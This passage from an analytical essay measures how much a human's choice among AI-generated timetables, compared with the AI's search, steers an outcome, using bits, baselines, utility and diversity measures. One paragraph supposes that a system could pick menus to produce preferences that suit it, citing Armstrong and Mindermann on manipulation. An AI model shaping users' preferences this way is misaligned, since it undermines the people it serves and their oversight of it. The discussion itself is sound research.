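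Suppose the manager cares about driving time and about fairness between drivers, but has no view on how to trade one against the other. Suppose also that the two are unrelated across random timetables, and that one timetable is in the top 1/32 for each. Only one random timetable in 1,024 is at least as good on both measures, which gives 10 bits. But the manager can't call a timetable worse if it is less fair but has a shorter driving time. If we count every timetable that isn't worse on both measures, the share is 63 in 1,024 and the score falls to about 4 bits. Any complete ordering that respects both concerns gives a figure between about 4 and 10 bits, and the manager's preferences don't determine which.

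Incomplete preferences also limit how far a person's ordering can narrow the options. A manager comparing eight random timetables on driving time and fairness can reject any that another beats on both. The timetable with the shortest driving time always remains. The next shortest remains only if it is fairer than the first, which has a probability of 1/2, and the third only if it is fairer than both, which has a probability of 1/3. Adding these probabilities, from 1 for the first timetable to 1/8 for the eighth, gives an average of 2.72 remaining timetables. The manager's existing ordering can't decide between them.

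Sometimes a person forms the deciding preference only after seeing the menu. For example, a manager might notice that one timetable brings every van back to the depot at noon, and realize that a shared lunch would be worth more than anything else on offer. If one proposal in a thousand has this feature, the pick scores about 10 bits under the new ordering. A lucky pick can score that much under a fixed ordering too. But if every menu contains some equally rare feature, and the manager always comes to value that feature most, then every pick from eight timetables scores about 10 bits, far above the average the cap allows. The proof of the cap does not apply here because it requires comparing the pick with a set of timetables that doesn't depend on the menu.

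The manager may have discovered something that always mattered to them, or the menu may have produced a passing enthusiasm. A system could also select its menus to produce preferences that suit it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may be manipulating or overriding people's preferences when it pushes them into situations where they choose very badly by their own reward function. To apply that test, we need to know what the manager wanted independently of what they picked. Later menus provide some evidence. If the manager keeps choosing shared lunches when other attractive features are available, the preference existed before those menus appeared, and the 3-bit cap applies to it again.

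## How the bits credited to the AI depend on the reference distribution

Even if everyone agrees to rank timetables by driving time, changing the reference distribution, or baseline, can remove nearly all of the AI system's 40 search bits. The change doesn't affect the manager's selection bits, because those are measured by comparing the manager's pick with the system's own proposals.

### A paragraph of English

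Text gives the most extreme figures. Suppose a language model writes a 600-character paragraph using only lower-case letters and spaces. If the baseline is random typing, all 27 characters are equally likely at every position, so singling out one character takes log2 27, or about 4.75 bits, and singling out the whole paragraph takes about 2,850 bits.

English is more predictable than random typing. *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) gives about 4.05 bits per character for text that matches only the letter frequencies of English, which reduces the paragraph's total to 2,430 bits. Spelling, grammar and sense make fluent English much more predictable still. If we assume roughly 1 bit per character, singling out the paragraph takes only 600 bits. In effect, there are 2^600 fluent paragraphs of this length among about 2^2,850 possible strings.

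A reader who prefers any fluent paragraph to any gibberish will therefore credit the model with about 2,250 bits just for writing English. If the paragraph is also so good that only one fluent paragraph in a thousand would do as well, it scores about 2,260 bits against random typing and 10 bits against fluent English. The larger figure mostly reflects how predictable English is. If fluent English took 1.5 bits per character instead of 1, that figure would fall by 300 bits, although the paragraph would be no worse.

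A user who picks one of four AI-generated paragraphs supplies at most 2 bits, whichever reference distribution we use. We credit the model with more than a thousand times as many bits as the user if we compare its paragraphs with random typing, but only five times as many if we compare them with fluent English.

### The same timetables with different baselines

The 40 bits for the timetables are measured against random assignments, in which each delivery goes to a random van and each van makes its stops in a random order. A competent dispatcher would do much better, because they know which streets are close together and when traffic is bad. As before, suppose one human draft in a thousand reaches the system's standard.

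Another possible baseline is the AI system's own output without search. Many planning programs first build a timetable by simple rules, such as giving each van one district, then improve it by trying thousands of changes. Suppose one in four of these first timetables already meets the standard. The table shows what each baseline implies for the same menu of eight, using these invented shares.

| Reference distribution | Share that meets the standard | Search bits | Cap on the manager's selection bits |
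|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random assignments | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 40 | 3 |
| A competent dispatcher's drafts | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| The system's first timetables, before any search | 1 in 4 | 2 | 3 |
| The system's finished proposals | all | 0 | 3 |

The last column never changes because the proof of the cap uses only the probability that the system proposes each timetable. If the baseline is the system's first timetables, the search supplies fewer bits than the manager could. The other 38 of the original 40 bits then come from the system's simple rules, which were written by whoever wrote the program.

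Even "random" can mean several things. *How to measure optimisation power* quotes a definition based on how many random tries it would take to find something as good, and criticizes it for leaving unclear what a random try is. Random assignments might include illegal timetables, such as those that keep a driver at the wheel for twenty hours. If only one random assignment in 2^20 is legal, and every timetable that meets the standard is legal, then leaving out the illegal ones cuts the search bits from 40 to 20. Yudkowsky changes baselines in a similar way in a 2008 essay also titled *Optimization*. He first compares a Toyota Corolla with every possible arrangement of its roughly 10^29 atoms, and then only with the running vehicles those atoms could form.

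A baseline can also inflate the figure. If we added 1,023 hopeless timetables for every one already on the list, the search would gain 10 bits without finding anything better. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a more extreme list, with one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a huge number in which they are broken in different ways. Anyone who prefers the first outcome would seem to be an extraordinarily powerful optimizer. The reader concluded that a measure of optimization has to account for what would have happened anyway.

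### What would have happened anyway

A wiki summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* uses the probability that the goal would come about without the optimizing process, rather than the random selection used in *Measuring Optimization Power*. For a delivery firm, the reference distribution would then be the dispatcher's drafts, because the dispatcher would draw up the timetable without the AI system. The AI would be credited with 10 bits.

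As Yudkowsky's remark about obvious solutions suggests, 10 bits may also feel more natural than 40 because people count only the improbability of what would take them some effort. Yudkowsky calls this quantity impressiveness and treats it as separate from optimization power because it depends on many facts about how humans think. His example is the IBM chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers made one large effort, while the machine had to solve a new problem in every game. Similarly, a timetabling program that runs on 250 working days a year is credited with 10,000 bits a year when measured against random assignments, but an observer may be impressed only once, by the program itself.

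Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, objects that removing the optimizer from the baseline is harder than it sounds. He discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport. The visitor can't predict any single turn but is confident of arriving. We might measure the friend's optimization power against a baseline in which the friend turns at random at every junction. But this baseline doesn't match the visitor's beliefs, because the visitor expects to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. To construct the baseline, the visitor has to forget that the friend is trying to get there, while remembering everything else about the city and the car. Demski suspects that a general procedure for this would already need a way to detect agents, in order to identify what the visitor should forget. He therefore regards the measure as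 a check on agents we have already found.

This objection has less force against a planning program, because the program is easy to locate and the firm can switch it off. But if dispatchers learned their best routes from last year's version, their drafts already contain some of its work, and we would have to decide whether to exclude that version's influence from the reference distribution too.

Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, complained that learning how an agent works seems to make its results less optimized. Someone who has written a search program knows roughly where it will end up, so a good result would not surprise them and would count as no optimization. Alex Altair replied that the measure is meant to be relative to a prior, meaning the probabilities someone assigns in advance. It measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed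 that no optimization was taking place, and we can calculate this without holding that belief. If we instead assume that an optimizer is at work, the surprise disappears, as it does in the last row of the table.

Baker still objected that for someone who knows everything, nothing will ever be an optimizer. An example in another reply seems to answer this objection. Suppose that a robot tidies a room that would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The robot then supplies 11 bits. Watching the robot succeed, or reading its code, doesn't change that figure. Learning more about how untidy the room would otherwise be can change it, but greater confidence that the room would be untidy raises it.

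Altair's reply and the robot example explain why knowledge of the system doesn't make the bits disappear, but they don't settle which prior to use. Another participant argued that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a default distribution that reflected this would already contain most of what we wanted to know about the task's difficulty. In response, the person who proposed the robot example suggested a controlled experiment that would compare the results of setting up the untidy room once with the robot and once without. This gives the default a practical meaning, although someone still has to choose what happens in the room without the robot.

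### Unlikely outcomes and optimized ones

An outcome can be extremely improbable without being optimized. If there are 2^100 equally likely timetables, each has a probability of 2^-100, so seeing any particular one is a surprise of 100 bits. But half of all timetables are at least as good as the timetable of median quality, so that timetable scores only 1 bit of optimization power.

Dembski and Marks mention a novel, *Gadsby*, that never uses the letter E. If E makes up a tenth of ordinary text and each character is independent, a 600-character passage without an E has a probability of 0.9^600, or about 1 in 2^91. This counts as 91 bits of optimization for an author who set out to avoid the letter, but a reader who doesn't care whether the text contains an E would give the passage no credit for leaving it out.

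A high score for optimization power can also be misleading if the baseline leaves out a simple cause. Suppose someone wants a page containing only the letter A, typed 600 times. Against random typing, this outcome scores about 2,850 bits, which is 600 more than the score for writing any fluent paragraph. But a stuck key would produce the same page, and with a baseline that allowed for stuck keys, the score might be only 10 or 20 bits.

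*An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) makes a similar complaint about William Dembski's method for detecting design in nature, which it says rules out natural causes too early and so forces an unwarranted conclusion of design. Yudkowsky says that audiences often ask whether his own argument is the same as the creationist argument that atoms shaken in a box would never form a rabbit. He agrees that shaking wouldn't produce a rabbit, but says creationists overlook natural selection, which keeps some chance mutations and discards others over billions of years.

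How much evidence a score provides also depends on what an optimizer would have achieved. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a setting where any optimizer would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though a random choice would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, if the planning system always reaches 40 bits when it works, a timetable that scores 10 bits suggests the search has failed.

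### Active information

Dembski and Marks have a measure of their own, active information, that is nearly identical to search bits. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things could only have come from an intelligent agent, and the measure belongs to a long dispute about computer simulations of evolution. Let p be the probability that a baseline search hits a chosen target, and q the probability that the actual search hits it. Then

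$$\text{active information}=\log_2\frac{q}{p}=(-\log_2 p)-(-\log_2 q).$$

Dembski and Marks call -log2 p the endogenous information, which measures how hard the problem is for the baseline search. They call -log2 q the exogenous information, which measures the difficulty that remains. In *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, Tellgren (2007) remarks that they like to take logarithms of probabilities and rename them information.

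Their example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses open it with probability 8 in 100,000, so the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. Someone who knows that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to consider. Eight guesses then succeed with probability 8 in 3,125, which leaves 8.6 bits of difficulty, so the hint supplied 5 bits.

For the delivery firm, the target is the set of timetables that meet the standard. Random assignments hit it once in 2^40 tries and the AI system hits it every time, so the system's active information is 40 bits, the same as its search bits. The dispatcher hits it once in a thousand drafts, which gives the dispatcher about 30 bits of active information. The remaining 10 bits are what the AI system gets when the dispatcher's drafts are the baseline. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) describes a better search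 as equivalent to drawing at random from a smaller space. The dispatcher's chance of meeting the standard is the same as that of a random draw from a space about a billion times smaller than the full one.

Dembski and Marks also calculate that Q random tries supply about log2 Q bits as long as success remains unlikely, so 1,024 tries supply only 1 bit more than 512. The manager's cap has the same form. If a program found its timetable by testing about a trillion random ones, almost all of its 40 bits would come from the number of tries.

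The dispute is mostly about who deserves the credit. Dembski and Marks argue that a search algorithm can't create information, and that any active information comes from the programmer who built knowledge of the problem into the search. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) explains their view using Weasel, Richard Dawkins's program that evolves a string of random letters into a line from *Hamlet*, and gives about 124 bits of active information for it. On their view, the information was already in the fitness surface (how fitness changes from one string to its neighbours), and selection only transferred it. By the same reasoning, the 40 bits for the timetables come from the road map, the driving times and the rules in the program. The search would fail without these, but they didn't produce the timetable on their own, and a ratio of two probabilities can't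 divide the credit between the data and the search that used it.

### The case against uniform baselines

Dembski and Marks justify treating all outcomes as equally likely by appealing to Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, under which we assign equal probabilities when we have no prior knowledge. They add that other baselines are possible.

Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't always give a single answer. A van making a 60-kilometre delivery at between 30 and 60 kilometres per hour takes between one and two hours. If every speed is equally likely, the van has a two-thirds chance of arriving within 90 minutes, so arriving in that time counts as 0.58 bits. If every duration is equally likely, the chance is one half, and the same trip counts as 1 bit.

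The statistician Olle Häggström makes a deeper criticism of Dembski's earlier use of the "no free lunch" theorems. These theorems state that all search algorithms that never try the same point twice do equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning values to the points. *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) shows that this average is equivalent to drawing each point's value independently at random. Knowing one point's value then doesn't help predict its neighbours' values. For timetables, this would mean that swapping two nearby stops changed the driving time as unpredictably as starting again from scratch. No search could then beat blind guessing, but driving times on real roads don't vary this way. Häggström notes that in almost all concrete problems we have at least a rough idea of how the values vary, and can use it to build an efficient search.

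*How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* adds that a uniform distribution over images makes it nearly certain that an image is plain grey. A uniform distribution is therefore a strong claim about the world, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance. Häggström made this point in the title of a 2007 reply to Dembski and Marks, *Uniform distribution is a model assumption*. Another critic, quoted in *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009), argues that scientists judge such assumptions by how accurately they predict and describe, not by how far they depart from uniformity.

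The arithmetic is still correct. Joe Felsenstein and Tom English criticized a later paper by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert. They accept all of its theorems, as *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) makes clear, but reject the conclusion that evolutionary search would do no better than blind search. Similarly, the 40 search bits correctly describe random timetables, but they don't measure how much the AI system improved on what the firm might otherwise have used.

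Later work on active information treats the baseline more explicitly as a hypothesis. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, start with a null distribution, which describes outcomes without tuning. They multiply the probability of each outcome x by e^(θf(x)), where f(x) is its score, and rescale the results to sum to one. Setting θ to zero gives the null distribution, and raising θ makes high-scoring outcomes more likely. From independent results of repeated searches, they can estimate the active information and test whether any tuning took place.

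### Choosing a baseline

Random assignments are the right baseline for showing how unlikely guessing is to produce a good timetable. A developer who wants to know whether longer searches are worth the computing time should use the system's first timetables, because they already reflect everything the simple rules can do. A firm deciding whether to buy the system should use the dispatcher's drafts as the baseline, or whatever else it would use instead of the system.

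The dispatcher's drafts also seem the best baseline for judging who steered the result. They show what the firm would have had without the AI system, just as a random pick from the menu shows what it would have had without the manager's judgement. The firm can also test this baseline. If it collected 300 independent drafts and none met the standard, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one draft in a hundred would, and so that the search supplied at least 6.6 bits.

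## How much better the chosen option is

Taking the best of eight independent timetables gains 2.48 bits on average, whether it saves the firm an afternoon of driving or a few seconds. *How to measure optimisation power* describes an extreme case in which an AI system's solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. To know how much better the chosen option is, we also need to know how much the options differ in quality.

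### The best of k independent draws

Suppose that driving time varies across the system's proposals along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour. The best of k independent proposals then beats the average proposal by

$$k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

standard deviations, where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. Any of the k proposals can be the best, which gives the factor of k. If the best one is at x, the other k-1 must all be below it, which has probability Φ(x)^(k-1).

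The best of two proposals is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.42 above it, according to Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives an average gap of 5.015 standard deviations between the highest and lowest of 100 draws. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the highest is on average half that distance above the mean, or 2.51. An approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24 for the highest of 1,000 draws.

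A manager who takes the best of eight therefore saves 1.42 hours compared with a typical proposal. Reading 1,000 timetables instead of eight would raise the saving to 3.24 hours, a little more than double for 125 times the reading. Gwern also gives a simple upper limit of √(2 ln k) standard deviations. This is well above the actual value when there are few options (2.04 rather than 1.42 for eight), but it shows how slowly the value rises. The limit grows with the square root of the number of bits, so doubling it takes four times as many bits, for example from 8 options (3 bits) to 4,096 (12 bits).

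The manager can expect these savings only if they can tell which timetable is best. If the manager's estimates and the true driving times are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the expected saving from eight timetables falls by half, to 0.71 hours.

### Quality with a ceiling or a long tail

When quality has a maximum, extra options can soon add very little. Suppose the share of deliveries that arrive on time under each proposed timetable is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The best of k timetables then averages k/(k+1), which is 89 percent for eight timetables, 99 percent for 100 and 99.9 percent for 1,000. The last 900 timetables add less than one percentage point. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* describes a more extreme case, in which no solution can be worth more than 1 and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to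 reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The commenter thinks this is the right result for the measure to give, because the problem leaves little room for improvement however good the optimizer is.

Other kinds of quality have a heavy tail, meaning a few options are worth many times the average. The standard model is the Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding a value x falls as a power of x, so the best of k draws grows as a power of k. *Economies of Extremes* (de Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014) applied this to a venture capital firm that received 3,631 proposals over eleven years, evaluated about 700 and invested in 35. The firm turned away another 66 proposals that looked interesting because it had no time to evaluate them.

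In their model, evaluating α times as many deals multiplies the value of the best ones by α^γ, where the tail index γ is larger for heavier tails. They estimated γ at about 0.4 from the returns of companies newly listed on stock markets. At that value, evaluating 9 percent more deals would raise the portfolio's value by 3.5 percent, or about $5 million for an average portfolio of $151 million. The estimate assumes that those returns are a good stand-in for the value of the firm's own deals, which its records couldn't show.

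For each of four distributions, the table shows how far the best of k draws is expected to exceed an average draw, in standard deviations of that distribution, along with the average gain in bits.

| Options (k) | Gain in bits | Uniform (has a ceiling) | Normal | Exponential | Pareto (γ = 0.4) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 2.48 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
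| 100 | 6.04 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 9.36 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 14.7 |

There is only one column of bits because the bits don't depend on the distribution. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), which studies how new ideas raise productivity, proves a closely related result. After K independent draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K, apart from some random variation. Jones compares this to temperature records. If weather patterns never changed, the chance that today was the hottest of K days would be 1/K, regardless of how much temperatures varied.

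With the exponential distribution, alone among the four, every extra bit adds the same amount, about 0.69 standard deviations. Each further bit adds less than the last if the distribution has a ceiling or is a bell curve, and more if it has a Pareto tail.

For a menu of eight, the gain is fairly similar across the four distributions, ranging from 1.21 to 1.72 standard deviations. For 1,000 options, it ranges from 1.73 to 14.7. The shape of the tail therefore matters much more for an automated search than for a person choosing from a short list, provided we measure each person's gain against the spread of the menu they see.

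That spread can be very small after a good search. Suppose driving time across random timetables follows a bell curve. The best of eight random timetables beats a typical one by 1.42 standard deviations. If all eight already meet the 40-bit standard, they are at least 7.05 standard deviations better than the mean, where the curve falls so steeply that the best beats a typical one by only about 0.23 standard deviations. Choosing gains the manager 2.48 bits in both cases but saves about six times as much driving time in the first. With the Pareto distribution in the table, by contrast, the best of eight averages 2.08 times the value of a single option however high the standard is, so choosing adds more when the options are already good.

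### Why utility has no fixed zero or unit

A measure that reflected how much better the chosen option is would need a utility function instead of a ranking. The usual way to obtain one is from a person's choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if these choices are consistent enough, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average.

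Suppose a firm could end up with one of three timetables, and its manager is equally happy with the middle one for certain or a gamble with a three-quarters chance of the best and a one-quarter chance of the worst. The middle timetable is then three-quarters of the way from worst to best, so we can assign the three timetables utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Utilities of 100, 103 and 104 represent the same preferences, and so do 0, 30 and 40, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Only comparisons between differences are meaningful, such as the first step up being three times as large as the second.

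Measures of relative improvement in utility don't work, because adding a constant to every utility changes them without changing which options are preferred. If the three timetables are equally likely by default, the average utility is 2.33. A plan that always delivers the middle timetable raises this to 3, an improvement of 29 percent. If we add 100 to every utility, the same improvement becomes 0.7 percent. Altair had this problem in 2012 when he tried to define optimization by how fast utility changes relative to its current level.

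Because Yudkowsky's measure ignores utility, it can also rank a worse plan above a better one. It gives the worst timetable 0 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the best 1.58. Tossing a coin between the worst and the best therefore averages 0.79 bits, more than always delivering the middle one. But the coin toss has an average utility of only 2, so the manager would prefer the middle timetable.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests that someone who knows the utility function could measure how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. This would rank the safer plan higher. But the method uses utility only to rank plans and then measures how rare plans at least that good are, so it doesn't show how much better one plan is than another.

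### Six requirements and what they leave

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who also wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, tried to work out what a better measure would have to satisfy. Their measure would take a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces and a utility function, and return a number. They set six formal requirements:

- **Continuity:** small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the result only slightly.
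- **No fixed unit:** multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
- **No fixed zero:** adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
- **Zero for no change:** an action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- **Strict monotonicity:** an action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- **Convex-linearity:** if a random device chooses between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

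They added an informal seventh criterion, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. It should provide information that expected utility doesn't, and an impossible catastrophe shouldn't change it.

The first six requirements leave almost no choice of score except expected utility. Convex-linearity requires an action's score to be the average of some number attached to each outcome. Strict monotonicity requires that average to rank actions in the same order as expected utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that two sets of numbers that rank every gamble the same way can differ only in their zero and unit. The number attached to each outcome is therefore its utility on some scale, and the fourth requirement sets that scale's zero at the default's expected utility.

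We still have to choose a unit, but nothing else. For example, we could pick two reference timetables and divide every gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between them. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out that a unit that depended more subtly on the default distribution and the utilities might still produce something interesting, so they treat the result as fairly strong evidence against such a measure, not proof.

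If the delivery firm values timetables by the hours of driving they save, it can measure the improvement in expected hours saved and doesn't need to convert those hours into bits.

One reader questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. Someone who wants money might earn more from a dull job than from an armed robbery, but getting away with the robbery could be harder. If optimization means achieving something difficult, it needn't increase with expected utility. Altair likewise holds that optimization needs only an ordering, and that an agent needs utilities when choosing between actions with uncertain results. These objections seem right if we want to measure difficulty, but then we can't also use the measure to determine how much the manager gained.

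### Utility as description length

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth (2021) shows how to express utility itself in bits. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more likely outcomes, using log2(1/m) bits for an outcome with probability m. We can therefore invent a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more likely, so that its code describes them in fewer bits.

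Raising 2 to the power of each of the three timetables' utilities gives weights of 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25, so the invented probabilities are 4, 32 and 64 percent. The descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Replacing the worst timetable with the best shortens the description by 4 bits, which equals the gain in utility. In general, the expected description length is a constant minus the expected utility, so minimizing the expected description length maximizes the expected utility.

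MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept this equivalence but object to using the saving to measure optimization. If we write the utilities as 0, 6 and 8 instead, the same replacement saves 8 bits, although neither the timetables nor the manager's preferences have changed. The number of bits is just the number of units of utility. Wentworth himself notes that the scale factor is free, and his aim is more general. The expected description length is the sum of an entropy and a KL divergence, so we can describe someone who maximizes utility as making the world both more predictable and more like the invented distribution.

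A reader of Wentworth's post gave an example showing that counting how far the possibilities shrink doesn't measure how much better the result is. In the example, a world has 2^100 possible states, and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest. Avoiding the hated states reduces the number of bits needed to describe the world's state from 100 to 99.58. The reduction is 0.42 bits whether the hated states are mildly annoying or disastrous.

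### The least disturbance that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five formal requirements. It starts with disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes away from the default, for better or worse. The action then gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. Any further disturbance was wasted. If P is the default distribution and Q ranges over all distributions that do at least as well as the action, the score is

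$$\min_Q D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

If the action lowers expected utility, its score is negative. The size of the score is the smallest disturbance to the action's own distribution that would bring expected utility back to the default level.

Take the plan that always delivers the middle timetable. The least disturbing way to reach an expected utility of 3 is to move one-sixth of the probability from the worst timetable to the best, which changes the probabilities from one-third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The score is

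$$\frac13\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/6}+\frac13\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/3}+\frac13\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/2}=0.14\text{ bits}.$$

The next table gives the scores of four possibilities on both measures, with Yudkowsky's averaged over the possible outcomes.

| What happens | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The default, one-third each | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
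| Always the middle timetable | 3.00 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| A coin toss between worst and best | 2.00 | 0.79 | -0.02 |
| Always the best timetable | 4.00 | 1.58 | Infinite |

Garrabrant's measure ranks all four in order of expected utility. Yudkowsky's gives a lower score to always getting the middle timetable than to the default, although the manager would be better off with the middle timetable.

The drawback appears when a second coin toss decides which of the two middle rows to follow. Convex-linearity would require the mixture to score the average of the two rows, or 0.06 bits. Garrabrant's measure gives 0.007, because the mixture has an expected utility of 2.5, only slightly above the default. The score therefore applies to a whole distribution and can't be divided among its outcomes, so we could score the manager's way of choosing but not the particular timetable the manager picked.

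The infinite score in the last row comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Here the average is weighted by the default probabilities, so an action scores very highly if it almost eliminates something that was likely by default. The cap of log2 k does not limit a divergence in this direction. Suppose half of the system's proposals are usable, the proposals are independent, and the manager cares only about getting a usable one. Choosing from eight reduces the chance of an unusable timetable from 1/2 to 1/256, which scores just over 3 bits, slightly above the cap of log2 8 = 3. With 100 proposals, the score on Garrabrant's measure is 49 bits, compared with a cap of 6.64.

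## When the options are near-duplicates

The calculation of expected savings from choosing assumed that the AI system produces its options independently, but real options are often near-duplicates. A planning program may return the best timetable it found along with seven small variations, and a language model asked eight times for a joke may produce the same one most of the time. In both cases, the person has fewer than eight meaningfully different options to choose from.

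### The effective number of options

Suppose seven of the eight timetables send every van out from the north depot and differ only in which of several identical vans takes which route. The eighth uses the south depot. This menu is less varied than one with four timetables of each kind, though both have two kinds. The effective number of options accounts for this difference. It is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the menu in bits, calculated as for a pick but with p_i as the share of the menu that belongs to kind i.

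Eight equally common kinds have an entropy H of 3 bits and an effective number of 8. Four timetables of each kind give 1 bit and an effective number of 2. For seven and one,

$$H=\frac78\log_2\frac87+\frac18\log_2 8=0.54\text{ bits},$$

and 2^0.54 is about 1.46. The menu therefore has less variety than a choice between two equally common kinds.

Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity. It belongs to a family called the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds. One Hill number is the count of kinds, which is 2 for this menu. Another is one divided by the chance that two random picks, made with replacement, are of the same kind, which gives 64/50, or 1.28.

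Someone still has to decide which options count as the same kind. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By that test, the seven north-depot timetables are one option for the manager, but they might be more than one for a driver who dislikes one of the vans.

### The Vendi score

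Timetables can also be partly alike, which a sorting into kinds ignores. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, use a similarity for each pair of options instead. For a menu of eight, the calculation has four steps:

1. Give each pair a similarity, here from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical, and put the results in an eight-by-eight table, or matrix. Each option has a similarity of 1 with itself.
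2. Divide every entry by 8.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvalues, eight numbers that show roughly how much of the menu lies along each independent direction of variation. With a suitable similarity function, none is negative and they add up to 1.
4. Treat the eigenvalues as shares, calculate their entropy and raise 2 to that power.

If the seven timetables are exact copies and have nothing in common with the eighth, the eigenvalues are 7/8, 1/8 and six zeros, so the Vendi score is again 1.46. If the seven are only near-copies, with a pairwise similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.125 and six of 0.0125, and the score rises to 2.15.

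The small differences among the near-copies therefore raise the score, whether or not the manager cares about them. The score depends heavily on the similarity function and ignores quality. Eight terrible timetables with nothing in common would score 8. Friedman and Dieng recommend using a separate measure of quality alongside the score.

### Three answers for seven copies and one different option

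A menu of seven near-duplicates and one different option has an entropy of 0.54 bits. The choice between the two kinds can carry up to 1 bit of information, and always choosing the odd kind can depart by 3 bits from the system's usual output. All three figures are correct because they measure different quantities.

The figure of 0.54 bits describes the menu. It is the average information that a random pick gives about the kind of timetable, so a developer can use it to measure how much variety the system offers.

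A colleague can learn at most 1 bit from the manager's pick about the kind of timetable the manager wanted, because there are only two kinds, north and south. The pick can carry more than 0.54 bits about the kind if the manager doesn't choose at random. If the manager needs the south depot on half of all days, and the colleague can't predict which days, the choice of kind carries the full bit.

The 3 bits come from comparing the manager's results with the system's proposals. If one in eight of the system's proposals is a south-depot timetable and every menu contains exactly one, a manager who always picks it makes that kind of timetable eight times as likely, as in the earlier example of free Sundays. Without the manager, seven days in eight would have had a north-depot timetable.

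Always taking the north-depot kind raises its probability from 7/8 to 1, which is only 0.19 bits. The 0.54 bits is the average of this figure and the 3 bits for always taking the rare kind, weighted by how often the system produces each. The rare kind has little effect on the effective number because the system rarely produces it, although a manager who insists on it changes the result the most. With four timetables of each kind, all three answers are 1 bit.

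The departure from the system's habits seems the right measure of how much the manager steered the result. Calculating it requires knowing those habits, and a single menu is weak evidence of them. If the proposals are independent, a system that produces a south-depot proposal one time in three will include exactly one in a menu of eight 16 percent of the time, and a system that produces one only one time in fifty will do so 14 percent of the time. Always getting a south-depot proposal would be a departure of 1.6 bits from the first system's habits and 5.6 bits from the second's, though with the second system the manager would have to go through fifty proposals on average to find one.

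Even if the share really is one in eight, about a third of menus would contain no south-depot timetable because the eight proposals are drawn independently. A manager who chooses one whenever possible shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of 1.11 bits, well below the 1.74 bits for eight proposals that never repeat.

### When the options share their quality

Timetables that look very different can still all be good or all be bad. If the planning program underestimates how long it takes to load a van, all eight timetables will run late, and the manager can't avoid the delay by choosing among them.

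We can express this with a correlation r between the qualities of any two options on a menu. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. A proof in *The graph alignment problem* (2024) splits equally correlated variables of this sort into a shared part and a private part:

$$X_i=\sqrt r\,Z_0+\sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i.$$

Here Z_0 is the same for every option on the menu, Z_i belongs to option i alone, and all of them are independent draws from the same bell curve. The best option is the one with the highest Z_i, because Z_0 raises or lowers all the options equally. Z_0 averages zero over many menus, so the expected gain is the gain for independent options multiplied by the square root of 1 - r.

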